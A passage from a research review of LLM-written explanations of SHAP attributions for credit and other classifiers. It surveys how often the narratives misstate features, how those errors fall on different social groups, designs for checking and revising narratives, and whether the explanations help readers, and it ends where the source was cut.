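The later results are therefore compatible with the earlier ones. Examples helped GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, as one would expect if LLMs can pick up a regular pattern from a few cases but not one in which a feature's effect depends on the values of others. A lender has little reason to have an LLM infer the reasons, since anyone who can run a boosted-tree classifier can also run TreeSHAP on it in a fraction of a second. Inferring them makes sense only for someone who can query a classifier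 but not inspect it, and even then a method such as LIME is available.

### A narrative that reversed its evidence

Pratama and Tseng gave their LLM the attributions, told it to translate them without inferring anything, and then checked one narrative line by line. The applicant was a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The classifier estimated a 94% risk of default. The narrative attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans.

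| Feature | Attribution | What the narrative claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | raised the risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | raised the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raised the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raised the risk |

The narrative left out the loan amount, which had almost three times the influence of the next feature and is the obvious problem with a loan as large as a year's income. It also reversed the direction of three features' effects and cited age, which was not among the four drivers in the prompt. A reader could not detect these errors from the style. The text is fluent, gets the risk band right and ends with a sensible recommendation to monitor the borrower.

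Pratama and Tseng think the LLM's prior beliefs about credit overrode the evidence. That fits the venture loan, since most people would call lending to a new business risky, but it does not fit income. The attribution shows that an income of $92,000 lowered the risk, as common sense suggests, and the narrative contradicted both.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It gave signed numbers for only four drivers, and income appears to come fifth by size in the published list, so the prompt may not have included the direction of income's effect. The prompt also separately listed the features that matter most to the model in general, and income was one of them. Given a high risk and a list that included income as important, an LLM could easily infer that income raised the risk.

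Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one narrative cannot show which explanation is right or how often such narratives fail. The LLM, Microsoft's phi-2, has 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the models most lenders would choose. The case still shows that strict instructions and a short list of drivers do not guarantee a faithful narrative.

### Error rates in ordinary prose

Three studies from the University of Antwerp measured how often such errors occur. They all explained random forests instead of boosted trees, but the error rates should roughly carry over because TreeSHAP produces the same kind of table for both, and the LLM is given only that table.

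In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four LLMs write 60 narratives each about exam results, credit risk and football awards. Each prompt contained the four features with the largest SHAP values. The LLMs correctly stated whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for 96% to almost 100% of features. People who followed the same instructions did so for 97%. They were better than most of the LLMs at keeping features in order but made slightly more mistakes with the values. When the LLMs received the same data with minimal instructions, their accuracy on direction dropped to between 77% and 92%.

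Accuracy per feature can make narratives sound more reliable than they are, because a reader receives the whole text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, scored 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3 that covered four features each. Sign accuracy was 96%, value accuracy 99% and rank accuracy 90%, yet 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. The count of 31 somewhat overstates the problem, because He and Martens picked the worst of four runs to have errors to repair, and a few of the errors were misreadings by the LLM that did the scoring.

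Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the largest test in October 2026. They took 100 people from each of four datasets, all of whom the classifier had assessed unfavourably. The imagined consequences were refused credit, a refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes and rejection by a law school. Five LLMs then wrote to each person in at most 250 words, using the three features with the largest SHAP values.

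| LLM | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

With three features per narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong direction in at most about 4% of its narratives. For GPT-4o mini, the share was at least 29% and could be as high as 86% if the errors rarely occurred in the same narrative. The LLM has more chances to make an error when narratives draw on more features, such as the ten in OCBC's.

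Mistral Large did worse here than an older version did in 2024, but the newer test was harder because every narrative had to justify bad news, sometimes when the main features supported a better outcome.

Data protection is a better reason than cost to use the smaller models. A lender can run a small model on its own computers and avoid sending applicants' details to an outside company, though on these figures the small model would be less accurate. Cost is a weak reason because, at the prices Van den Bulck and colleagues list, a 250-word narrative from Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about a quarter of a cent, plus a roughly similar amount for the prompt.

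### Do errors cluster where attributions contradict common sense?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this directly by giving the LLMs false attributions. They reversed the order of the four features and flipped every sign, so that a table might list scoring five goals as making a football team less likely to win the award. Depending on the LLM, 15% to 31% of the signs flipped back to the truth, compared with the 1% to 4% or so expected from the LLMs' usual error rate. In the exam data, the LLMs most often corrected the sign for the number of classes a student had failed before, which was the hardest false sign to justify. They hardly ever restored the original order of importance, perhaps because common sense is a better guide to whether failing a class is bad than to whether it matters more than absences.

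The LLMs made sign errors several times more often when a sign conflicted with common sense, but they still followed most of the absurd signs. The researchers used a language model to measure how surprising the background reasoning in these narratives was, hoping that false claims would stand out. Reasoning based on false tables was not consistently more surprising than reasoning based on true ones, and for two of the four LLMs it was less surprising, so smooth wording does not help readers spot an error.

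Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency with genuine attributions. In the German credit data, three facts that sound bad lowered the predicted risk: having no current account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". The label is misleading, since over 40% of accepted applicants had it. These three accounted for 43% of the sign errors in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, so even the best models were less reliable here than overall. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases because it equated more experience with more stability. AlMarri and colleagues suspected that the wording of feature names similarly led LLMs to misdescribe their own predictions.

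Common sense does not explain all the errors. In a third of the student cases, all three main features lowered the predicted risk of failing. This could happen because the researchers set the threshold for remedial classes at only a 10% risk, which a student doing fairly well could still exceed. Two of the LLMs then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. This justified the decision but contradicted both common sense and the attributions, since a clean record is good by either measure. GPT-4o mini sometimes misstated the facts instead. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

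These errors have the same pattern as the one about income in Pratama and Tseng's narrative. Across the study, 86% of sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The explainer's tendency to write a consistent story may also account for part of the result with false attributions. The largest SHAP values usually point towards the predicted outcome, so flipping their signs creates a table that conflicts with the prediction as well as with common sense. Flipping only the signs that agree with the prediction, or only those that oppose it, could separate the two causes.

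The hypothesis is therefore right but too narrow. Sign errors cluster where an attribution conflicts with the direction the LLM would predict from general knowledge or from the decision itself. This is a problem for people who rely on the narratives, because they could not have guessed these attributions themselves. A loan officer already knows that a large loan is risky. An average accuracy based mostly on such obvious cases will overstate how well the explainer handles the informative ones.

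### Who receives the false reasons

If particular feature values trigger errors, people who have those values get worse explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such differences between social groups, using classifiers that did not take sex, age, race or health as inputs. They wrote three versions of each prompt: one that disclosed these characteristics to the LLM, one that withheld them, and one that changed one of them, for example by presenting a woman as a man.

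The error about work experience fell mainly on women and young employees. In the promotion data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. It did so for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67% of older ones. Describing the younger employees as older barely changed their result (32%), so the errors stemmed from their experience, not their age. An explainer can therefore apply the same rule to everyone and still misinform one group far more often.

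The study found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, none involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. These two models made too few errors for their accuracy to differ much between groups. More faithful models still produced narratives that differed in content and tone. When the prompt included the race of law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 38% of non-white applicants an assurance that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the prompt presented the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%.

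The assurance is true, but it takes up some of the 250 words. Claude's narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included their race, and 28% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 used a less positive tone for boys than for girls in the student data, and the difference disappeared when the prompt left out the student's sex.

Some of these differences involve false reasons that the accuracy scores can miss. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and in 2% of those for other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used health. A narrative containing that claim can still have perfect rank, sign and value accuracy for the three main features.

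Withholding the personal characteristics removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but it did not stop the weaker models from misreporting attributions. It also lowered GPT-4o mini's value accuracy for women in the promotion data from 96% to 84%, because the model replaced more of their real details with invented ones. Differences between groups were not significant only when a more faithful model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1) was given a prompt without the characteristics. With 100 people per dataset, the study could still have missed smaller differences.

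## Which designs and checks make the written reasons more faithful?

The largest measured improvement comes from comparing each narrative with the attribution table and returning any errors to the explainer. In one test, this cut the share of narratives with errors from 30% to 3%. Changes to the prompt have had small or unmeasured effects. A fixed template, in which ordinary code inserts the features and their directions into prewritten sentences, makes none of these errors, so an LLM is worth using only if it adds something that a template can't.

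### Examples and grades

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that relies mostly on the prompt. It uses GPT-4o both as a Narrator that writes the text and as a Grader that scores it.

1. The developer lists the features with the largest SHAP values, each with its own value and its contribution.
2. The developer adds a sentence about what the model predicts, and up to five handwritten narratives as examples of the desired style.
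3. The Narrator writes the narrative.
4. The Grader scores its accuracy, its completeness and how well it matches the style of the examples. A formula scores conciseness by counting words.
5. If the score is too low, the system can show the reader an ordinary chart of the SHAP values instead.

The researchers generated 2,197 narratives from 169 explanations, using 13 versions of the prompt. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 4.

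| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One handwritten, three by the LLM | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Accuracy is pass or fail, so 3.11 means that about 78% of narratives passed. The handwritten examples made the text shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate. The LLM-written examples reduced accuracy less, perhaps because the Grader had already given each of them full marks for accuracy. The last row may overstate accuracy, because the paper's breakdown by dataset for its two best prompts averages only about 3.2, not 3.8.

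The Grader probably deducted some marks by mistake. One set of narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size", and the Grader failed all of them, probably because it had no information about typical file sizes. It also failed an accurate narrative about a mushroom whose lack of smell had raised the predicted risk that it was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was cautious because the subject is dangerous. It may also have relied on common sense, as explainers do, since a foul smell is a more familiar warning sign than no smell.

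The Grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. The researchers had revised its prompt until it did well on those same 50, so its agreement on new narratives would probably be lower. Before the revisions, it regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the narrative gave the feature's value correctly. Developers therefore need to test an LLM grader on known errors of this kind before relying on it.

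### Interaction values in the prompt

Explainers often misreport an attribution that sounds wrong. Rezaei and colleagues' prompt therefore requires the LLM to take another step when a feature's effect contradicts what engineers expect. The LLM must consult the SHAP interaction values, which show how much each pair of features contributes to the prediction, and revise its explanation.

The two-tree loan model shows why this could help. Its SHAP values give a low income +0.1 even for a small loan, where income makes no difference. The interaction values instead give +0.2 for the low income alone and −0.2 for its combination with a small loan. An explainer given both numbers can calculate that they cancel.

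Two specialists rated explanations of 40 predictions without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged 97.5% correct with the new prompt and 96.3% with a simple prompt that contained only the ordinary SHAP values, a difference of one rating in 80. With the new prompt, the share that covered the most important points rose from 88.8% to 95.0%, and the average usefulness rating rose from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5. The new prompt therefore mainly improved what the explanations covered. It also gave more detailed instructions, so the interaction values it added may explain only part of the improvement.

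### Medical guidelines in the prompt

Some medical systems give the explainer outside knowledge as well as attributions. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe one for models that predict whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its prompt combines the model's main drivers, the patient's measurements and notes, terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and published danger thresholds for the measurements. Ordinary code generates the parts of the prompt about the drivers and measurements.

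The researchers generated 30 narratives from the same evidence. The features mentioned in the narratives made up 94% of the total size of the main attributions, but the narratives gave the correct name, value and direction for only 72% of the features they were supposed to cover. The LLM also added claims that none of its sources supported, despite strict rules against this. A smaller LLM sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the patient was receiving neither.

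A second LLM gave the narratives an overall score of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a plain-text version of the SHAP values. The gap came mostly from usefulness and from how well the text helped a reader make sense of the case. For faithfulness, the scores were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. A plain copy of the SHAP values should score close to 1 for faithfulness, so this judge was a poor measure of it. (The numbers in the plain-text version varied slightly between runs, which may have cost it some marks.)

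*HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a similar prototype for liver disease. The prototype searches a library of mainly clinical guidelines and adds the two most relevant passages to the prompt, alongside the predicted risk and the five largest attributions. The paper reports no results for text quality because the records of that evaluation no longer exist. For cirrhosis, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for FIB-4, a simple index based on age and three blood-test results. This comparison is very uncertain because the test included only five patients with cirrhosis. Still, a well-referenced narrative could make a weak prediction look more authoritative than it is.

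Neither study shows that outside knowledge makes the reasons more faithful, and it could easily make them less so. A guideline can explain why high blood urea is dangerous, but it can't show whether urea raised this patient's score. The heart-failure classifiers did not use the patient's notes, so a condition that appears only in the notes cannot have influenced the prediction. NEURON's prompt helps by keeping the drivers and the notes in separate sections, but the final paragraph combines them, so a doctor reading it cannot tell which facts affected the score.

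### Three rules applied to a loan refusal

A program can check the finished narrative against the attribution table, since instructions in the prompt do not guarantee that it is faithful. Three rules cover the most serious errors.

- **Membership:** every feature that the narrative cites as a reason is on the list that the explainer received.
- **Direction:** the narrative describes each feature as raising or lowering the score, in line with the sign of its attribution.
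- **Coverage:** the features in the narrative make up enough of the total size of the attributions, for example 80%.

The refused applicant from the earlier example has a high income and wants a large loan, with SHAP values of +1.1 for the amount and −0.3 for the income. The explainer might write, "We refused this application because the large amount requested and the applicant's income both raised the risk."

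| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Amount and income are both on the list | Pass |
| Direction | The amount's value is +1.1 and the text has it raising the risk | Pass |
| Direction | The income's value is −0.3 and the text has it raising the risk | **Fail** |
| Coverage | The two features account for 1.4 out of 1.4 | Pass |

After the program reports that income lowered the risk, the explainer can write a new version that passes: "We refused this application because of the large amount requested. The applicant's high income lowered the risk, but not by enough."

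The narrative that Pratama and Tseng checked by hand would have failed all three rules because it cited age, reversed directions and omitted the loan amount.

The rules don't check a feature's value or the order of importance, so some errors still get through. For example, "The applicant's modest income lowered the risk" would pass even though this applicant's income is high. The program must also find the claims in the text. A word search will find "loan amount" but not "asked to borrow as much as they earn in a year", so researchers usually have an LLM list the claims and leave only the comparison to code.

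### Returning errors for revision

He and Martens built a system that repeatedly checks the rank, sign and value of every feature and has the explainer correct any errors.

1. An LLM lists the claims in the narrative, and code compares them with the SHAP table.
2. The explainer receives a message about any errors and rewrites the narrative.
3. The loop stops when the check finds no errors or the system reaches its limit on revisions.

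They tested three main versions of the message. The simplest names only the feature and the kind of error, for example that the value for savings is wrong. Another adds instructions for fixing the error. A third also includes an LLM editor's suggestions for improving the text's flow. All the LLMs revised the same 100 narratives. The check with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had initially found errors in 30 of them, and the table shows how many still had reported errors after two revisions.

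| LLM | Kind of error only | With instructions for fixing | With instructions and a style editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could find the right correction in the table without instructions, while the other three models needed them. The instructions may have held the stronger models back by restricting what they could change. One narrative listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The explainer was instructed only to reorder the features, so it left the misleading phrase in place.

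The style editor undid much of the benefit. Its suggestions included grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, and sometimes reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. As with Explingo's examples, improving the style made the explanations less faithful.

The loop corrected most of the common-sense errors. In one of the original narratives, the explainer wrote that a lack of family support had lowered a student's predicted chance of passing, when it had actually raised it. A check against the table catches this as easily as any other sign error because it doesn't rely on assumptions about families or exams.

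Some of the remaining errors were false alarms, including three of the five narratives still flagged for DeepSeek. The LLM that read the narratives could not tell which feature mattered more when the wording was vague, such as "slightly" or "minor". Having five LLMs read each narrative and taking a majority vote reduced the number flagged for Claude from 3 to 1, but increased it from 5 to 9 for DeepSeek, which was better than the others at this task.

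These results probably overstate the improvement. The original narratives were the worst of four sets, so there was more to fix. More importantly, He and Martens used the same check to decide when to stop revising and to count the faithful narratives, so a narrative counted as faithful if the check missed its errors. They did not look for missed errors by hand. They relied on the earlier test in which an LLM flagged all 60 narratives written from scrambled SHAP values, but those narratives probably contained several errors each, which made them easier to catch than a narrative with one.

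Longer narratives were also harder to correct. With eight features instead of four, the loop still improved accuracy for all five LLMs, but their final accuracy was lower. A bank that includes ten features, as OCBC does, should expect more errors to remain than the table shows.

### A second LLM as verifier

A fixed comparison cannot detect invented background reasoning in a narrative. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second LLM, the verifier, to judge the whole text. The verifier follows 15 instructions covering faithfulness, logic, completeness and unsupported claims, then accepts or rejects the explanation and gives a reason. A rejected explanation goes back to the explainer with that reason, up to ten times.

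They tested three fairly small LLMs in both roles and labelled the explanations by hand. The counts below come from the paper's results table.

| Explainer | Verifier | Faulty explanations caught | Good explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b | qwen3:30b | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 |
| gpt-oss:20b | deepseek-r1:14b | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 |
| qwen3:30b | gpt-oss:20b | 170 of 188 | 30 of 271 |
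| qwen3:30b | deepseek-r1:14b | 4 of 188 | 3 of 271 |
| deepseek-r1:14b | gpt-oss:20b | 181 of 234 | 19 of 486 |
| deepseek-r1:14b | qwen3:30b | 183 of 234 | 80 of 486 |

With the best pair, the share of faulty explanations that would reach a reader fell from 22% to just under 4%. (The paper's text gives 164 caught instead of 182, apparently because it also subtracts the 18 good explanations the verifier rejected.) As a verifier, deepseek-r1:14b was nearly worthless, but its overall accuracy on gpt-oss:20b's output was still 76% because it accepted almost everything and most of those explanations were good. Developers should therefore measure how many faulty explanations a verifier catches, not its overall accuracy.

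The researchers also planted six kinds of error in good explanations: moving the most important feature, swapping two minor ones, reversing a relationship, leaving out a feature, adding an invented claim and cutting the text short. The verifier qwen3:30b judged every case correctly, while gpt-oss:20b judged 96.7% correctly and deepseek-r1:14b 40%. Without the 15 instructions, the accuracy of the two better verifiers fell by about seven percentage points each. But qwen3:30b missed 27 of the 209 faulty explanations that gpt-oss:20b had produced on its own. Tests with planted errors are therefore useful for rejecting a bad verifier, but they overstate a good one's accuracy.

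Returning faulty explanations for revision also seemed to work well. Three of the four pairs tested each got 63 of 65 explanations accepted, and the fourth got 64. Acceptance means only that the verifier flagged no further problems. The process takes about three minutes per explanation, which is slow for a chatbot but manageable for a bank that investigates a hundred alerts a week.

This study is weak evidence about sign errors in loan decisions. Its two tests with XGBoost used scores for each feature's overall importance to the model, which have no sign and do not concern any particular person. One version of the verifier's instructions requires it to check that the explanation states no directions of effect.

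### Training a small model to predict and explain

Another approach is to train a language model on narratives that have already passed the checks. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) do this in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* to replace both the predictive model and the explainer. The predictive model they replace estimates how much taking advanced mathematics raises an American student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college.

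1. Calculate the estimate for each student and break it down into an average, the contributions of the main features, the effect of one pair of features, and a remainder that these do not explain.
2. Have a large LLM write up each breakdown, using only its numbers and a few stock phrases that describe the model's general patterns.
3. Reject or repair any text that fails an automatic check. The roughly 7,300 accepted texts cost less than $4 to generate.
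4. Fine-tune a small language model, with about 2 billion active parameters, to produce the estimate, breakdown, explanation and recommendation from the student's details alone.

The finished model runs on a laptop, so student records never leave the machine. Pan and colleagues audited it in four layers, using 1,834 students who were not in the training data.

| Layer | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
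| Text | The numbers add up, and the prose matches the breakdown | 98.8% passed |
| Features | The main feature is the same as in the original model | 81% matched |
| Decisions | The recommendation is the same as the original model's | 98.1% matched |
| Harm | The model identifies students whom the course would not help | 0 of 34 |

The decision result is no better than recommending the course to everyone, because that is what the small model did. The original model advised against the course for 34 of these students. Fewer than 2% of all students had a negative estimate, so the small model had too few examples to learn from. Its estimates also correlated with the original model's at only 0.71.

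The 98.8% looks much better because the text check compares the prose with a breakdown that the small model wrote itself. In simulations, the small model's correlation with the truth was about 0.92 when the training data contained the true effects and 0.73 when it contained noisy estimates of them, but about 99.8% of the texts passed in both cases. Passing the check is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate is right.

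For a lender, this design gives up the main advantages of the pair. The small model makes its own predictions, so the lender would be replacing an accurate classifier with a less accurate copy, and could not use TreeSHAP to explain the copy's predictions. It would be safer to keep the boosted trees and use the same training to teach a small LLM only to translate their attributions, though the study did not test this.

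The remainder in the breakdown is worth copying because most translators receive only a few features, and readers of their narratives may think these explain the entire score. A closing sentence such as "other factors together lowered the risk slightly" would correct this.

### What an LLM adds to a template

A template needs no language model. For the loan refusal, a developer could write these two sentences once: "The model estimates a [risk] chance of default. [Feature 1] [raised/lowered] the risk most, and [feature 2] [raised/lowered] it." Code then fills in the slots from the attribution table: "The model estimates a 55% chance of default. The large amount requested raised the risk most, and the applicant's high income lowered it."

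The code chooses "raised" or "lowered" from the sign, so it cannot misstate a direction. It also cannot leave out the largest driver or cite a feature that isn't on the list. A developer can still make a mistake, such as treating a positive number as good news. A few tests before launch will find it, and correcting it fixes every later narrative. An LLM can describe a feature correctly for a hundred applicants and get it wrong for the next. Even with checks, the best results in the main tests above had errors in 1% to 4% of texts. In a further run by He and Martens, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised a better set of narratives and the final versions had no reported errors, though the check may have missed some.

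An LLM needs to be told what the columns mean, much as a template needs someone to write a phrase for every feature, which is the usual objection to templates. OCBC's prompt already supplies those meanings and typical values, which is most of what a template would need to describe an inflow as unusually large.

An LLM can do several things that a template does badly. If four of the ten features a bank lists all reflect the same sudden inflow of money, an LLM can describe them as one event, while a simple template produces four similar sentences. An LLM can also adapt the wording for an analyst or a customer, and answer follow-up questions. However, the style editor introduced errors by grouping features.

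There is little evidence on how much readers would lose if a template replaced the LLM. In the heart-failure study, the LLM judge rated the narratives 0.82 for usefulness and the plain-text SHAP values 0.50. Mermigkis and colleagues found that gpt-oss:20b reduced the schooling needed to read an explanation from about 22 years to 13. Both studies compared the LLM's text with something close to raw output. Neither tried a template with carefully written phrases, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

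A lender can combine templates with an LLM. Code states the reasons using a template, and the LLM rewrites or adds to those sentences. A program then checks the result, and if it still fails after two revisions, the reader gets the template version. This costs little, and if the check works, the reader always gets an explanation faithful to the attributions.

### What the checks cannot test

Many of the scores for these designs depend on an LLM's rating of a text. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such ratings match human ones. They had an LLM rate the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The LLM took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, which is high enough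 to help a developer choose between explanation formats but too low to trust the rating of any single explanation. The study covered the direct output of explanation methods, not narratives written by LLMs.

One technical measure of faithfulness is how much the classifier's output changes when the features an explanation ranks highest are removed. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that such measures do not capture how people read or use an explanation. An LLM rater is given the explanation, the prediction and some facts about the case, but it cannot run the classifier, so its faithfulness rating reflects only whether the explanation looks faithful. Agreement between LLM and human ratings doesn't solve this, because a person with the same information could not tell whether the explanation is faithful either.

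Comparing a narrative with the attribution table avoids that problem but, as He and Martens acknowledge, assumes the attributions are correct. Using a template also relies on that assumption.

For the small loan in the two-tree model, "the applicant's low income raised the risk" would therefore pass every rule, although income makes no difference to that loan's score. A developer could catch this by running the classifier again with a high income and checking whether the score changes. With boosted trees, this takes a fraction of a second, so a program could do it for every reason in a narrative, as long as the changes are realistic.

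## Do the explanations help people use the predictions well?

Readers like written explanations, and lay readers understand a model's reasons better from them than from a chart of SHAP values. There is much less evidence that the explanations lead to better decisions. None of three controlled trials found that simply adding LLM-written explanations to a prediction made people significantly more accurate. In two of the three, people who got explanations followed the model more often, including when it was wrong. The trials tested members of the public, so it is less certain how loan officers and doctors would respond.

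### What readers like and understand

The most favourable evidence comes from Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They trained random forests on data about students, football matches and German borrowers, and had GPT-4 turn the SHAP values for a prediction into a story of at most eight sentences. In a survey of 66 people recruited online, readers found the narratives convincing 93% of the time, compared with 78% for 36 data scientists.

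The online readers found the narratives plausible, but they did not see the SHAP values, so they could not judge whether the narratives were faithful to them. One narrative in the paper describes a refused loan applicant as living in their own house, although the applicant's data list them as renting.

Another survey tested whether narratives improve understanding. Sixty-eight people acted as bank employees and each answered the same four questions about two applicants, using a narrative for one and a SHAP chart for the other.

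| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The large gap on the first question may be partly due to the prompt, which told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. Still, people clearly got more from the text than from the chart. The narratives made no difference on the last question, which is the closest to a real decision. However, that question measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether their decisions were right, and the study had no group without an explanation.

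People's impressions of the narratives were not always accurate either. In the same survey, 72% preferred the narratives for speed, but respondents took about 11% longer to answer with them. Among the data scientists, 83% would use the narratives to explain a prediction to a general audience, but only 39% said the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding.

Readers may like these explanations partly because they are text, regardless of who or what wrote them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two attribution methods with members of the public and medical students. One method seemed easier to understand and more trustworthy, but much of its advantage came from participants' preference for text over charts. Text from a simple template might therefore provide part of the same benefit.

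Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared templates with an LLM in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. Twenty people rated answers to questions about credit and diabetes predictions, and found the LLM's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. Lay raters also thought the LLM's answers were more factually correct than the template's, while experts thought they were less correct. Raters within each group hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Agreement was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers' ratings therefore can't replace comparing a narrative with the attributions.

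### What makes a narrative score well

LLM ratings have a similar weakness. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 narratives about forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the LLM and the prompt. Two LLMs scored each narrative from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

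The choice of LLM affected the scores most. DeepSeek-R1's narratives averaged 4.66 and GPT-4o's 4.29, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored lower than both. Elaborate prompts helped little. A plain instruction scored 4.36, while a method that merges several drafts scored 4.50 and used seven times as much text. Asking the LLM to reason step by step lowered the scores.

Narratives based on SHAP values averaged 4.28, barely above the 4.24 for those written without attributions. Only the score for relevance to experts rose significantly. An autonomous explainer can therefore score almost as well as a translator, although Geng and colleagues found that autonomous explainers usually name the wrong features. Narratives about a conventional statistical model scored lower than those about the machine-learning models, even though two of those models forecast much less accurately.

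### Five experiments with an energy forecaster

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, the same group (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether highly rated narratives help with a task. They used XGBoost to forecast the household's electricity use. The model outputs a number instead of a class, but TreeSHAP explains it in the same way. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for each of 60 weeks. The two LLMs also served as the readers, or judges, and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

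| Judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
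| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows belong to one experiment. In the other four experiments, the narratives brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Estimating the error may also have been nearly impossible. The judges had to choose among four error sizes, and "medium" was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks. Always choosing "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were with any kind of help. If the inputs and SHAP values don't show how wrong a forecast is, a narrative based on them can't either. The test with three changed inputs is fairer, because the judges did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

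In the placebo test, some judges received a narrative written for a different week. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The results are consistent with that, but the differences are small and the increase with the wrong narrative was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

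The strongest result concerns corrupted inputs. The researchers replaced recent electricity use with falsely low figures in cold seasons and falsely high ones in warm seasons, then ran XGBoost and TreeSHAP again. Judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

The narratives also made the judges slightly more likely to accept normal forecasts. They seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, without clearly weakening their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones. On these figures, narratives would raise overall accuracy slightly if fewer than about 18% of forecasts had corrupted inputs, and lower it otherwise. But missing a bad forecast is usually worse than double-checking a good one.

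Using LLMs as readers let the researchers run thousands of controlled comparisons, and the results apply directly to systems in which one LLM reviews predictions that another has explained. They are weaker evidence about people. An LLM can read a table of SHAP values, so a narrative that repeats the table gives it little new information. People may gain more from the text because many of them can't read such a table, as the survey by Martens and colleagues showed. But Lukassen and colleagues think people may also be more easily swayed by fluent writing than LLMs are. An LLM's confidence rating is also just another output, and may not work like a person's confidence.

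### Three trials with human readers

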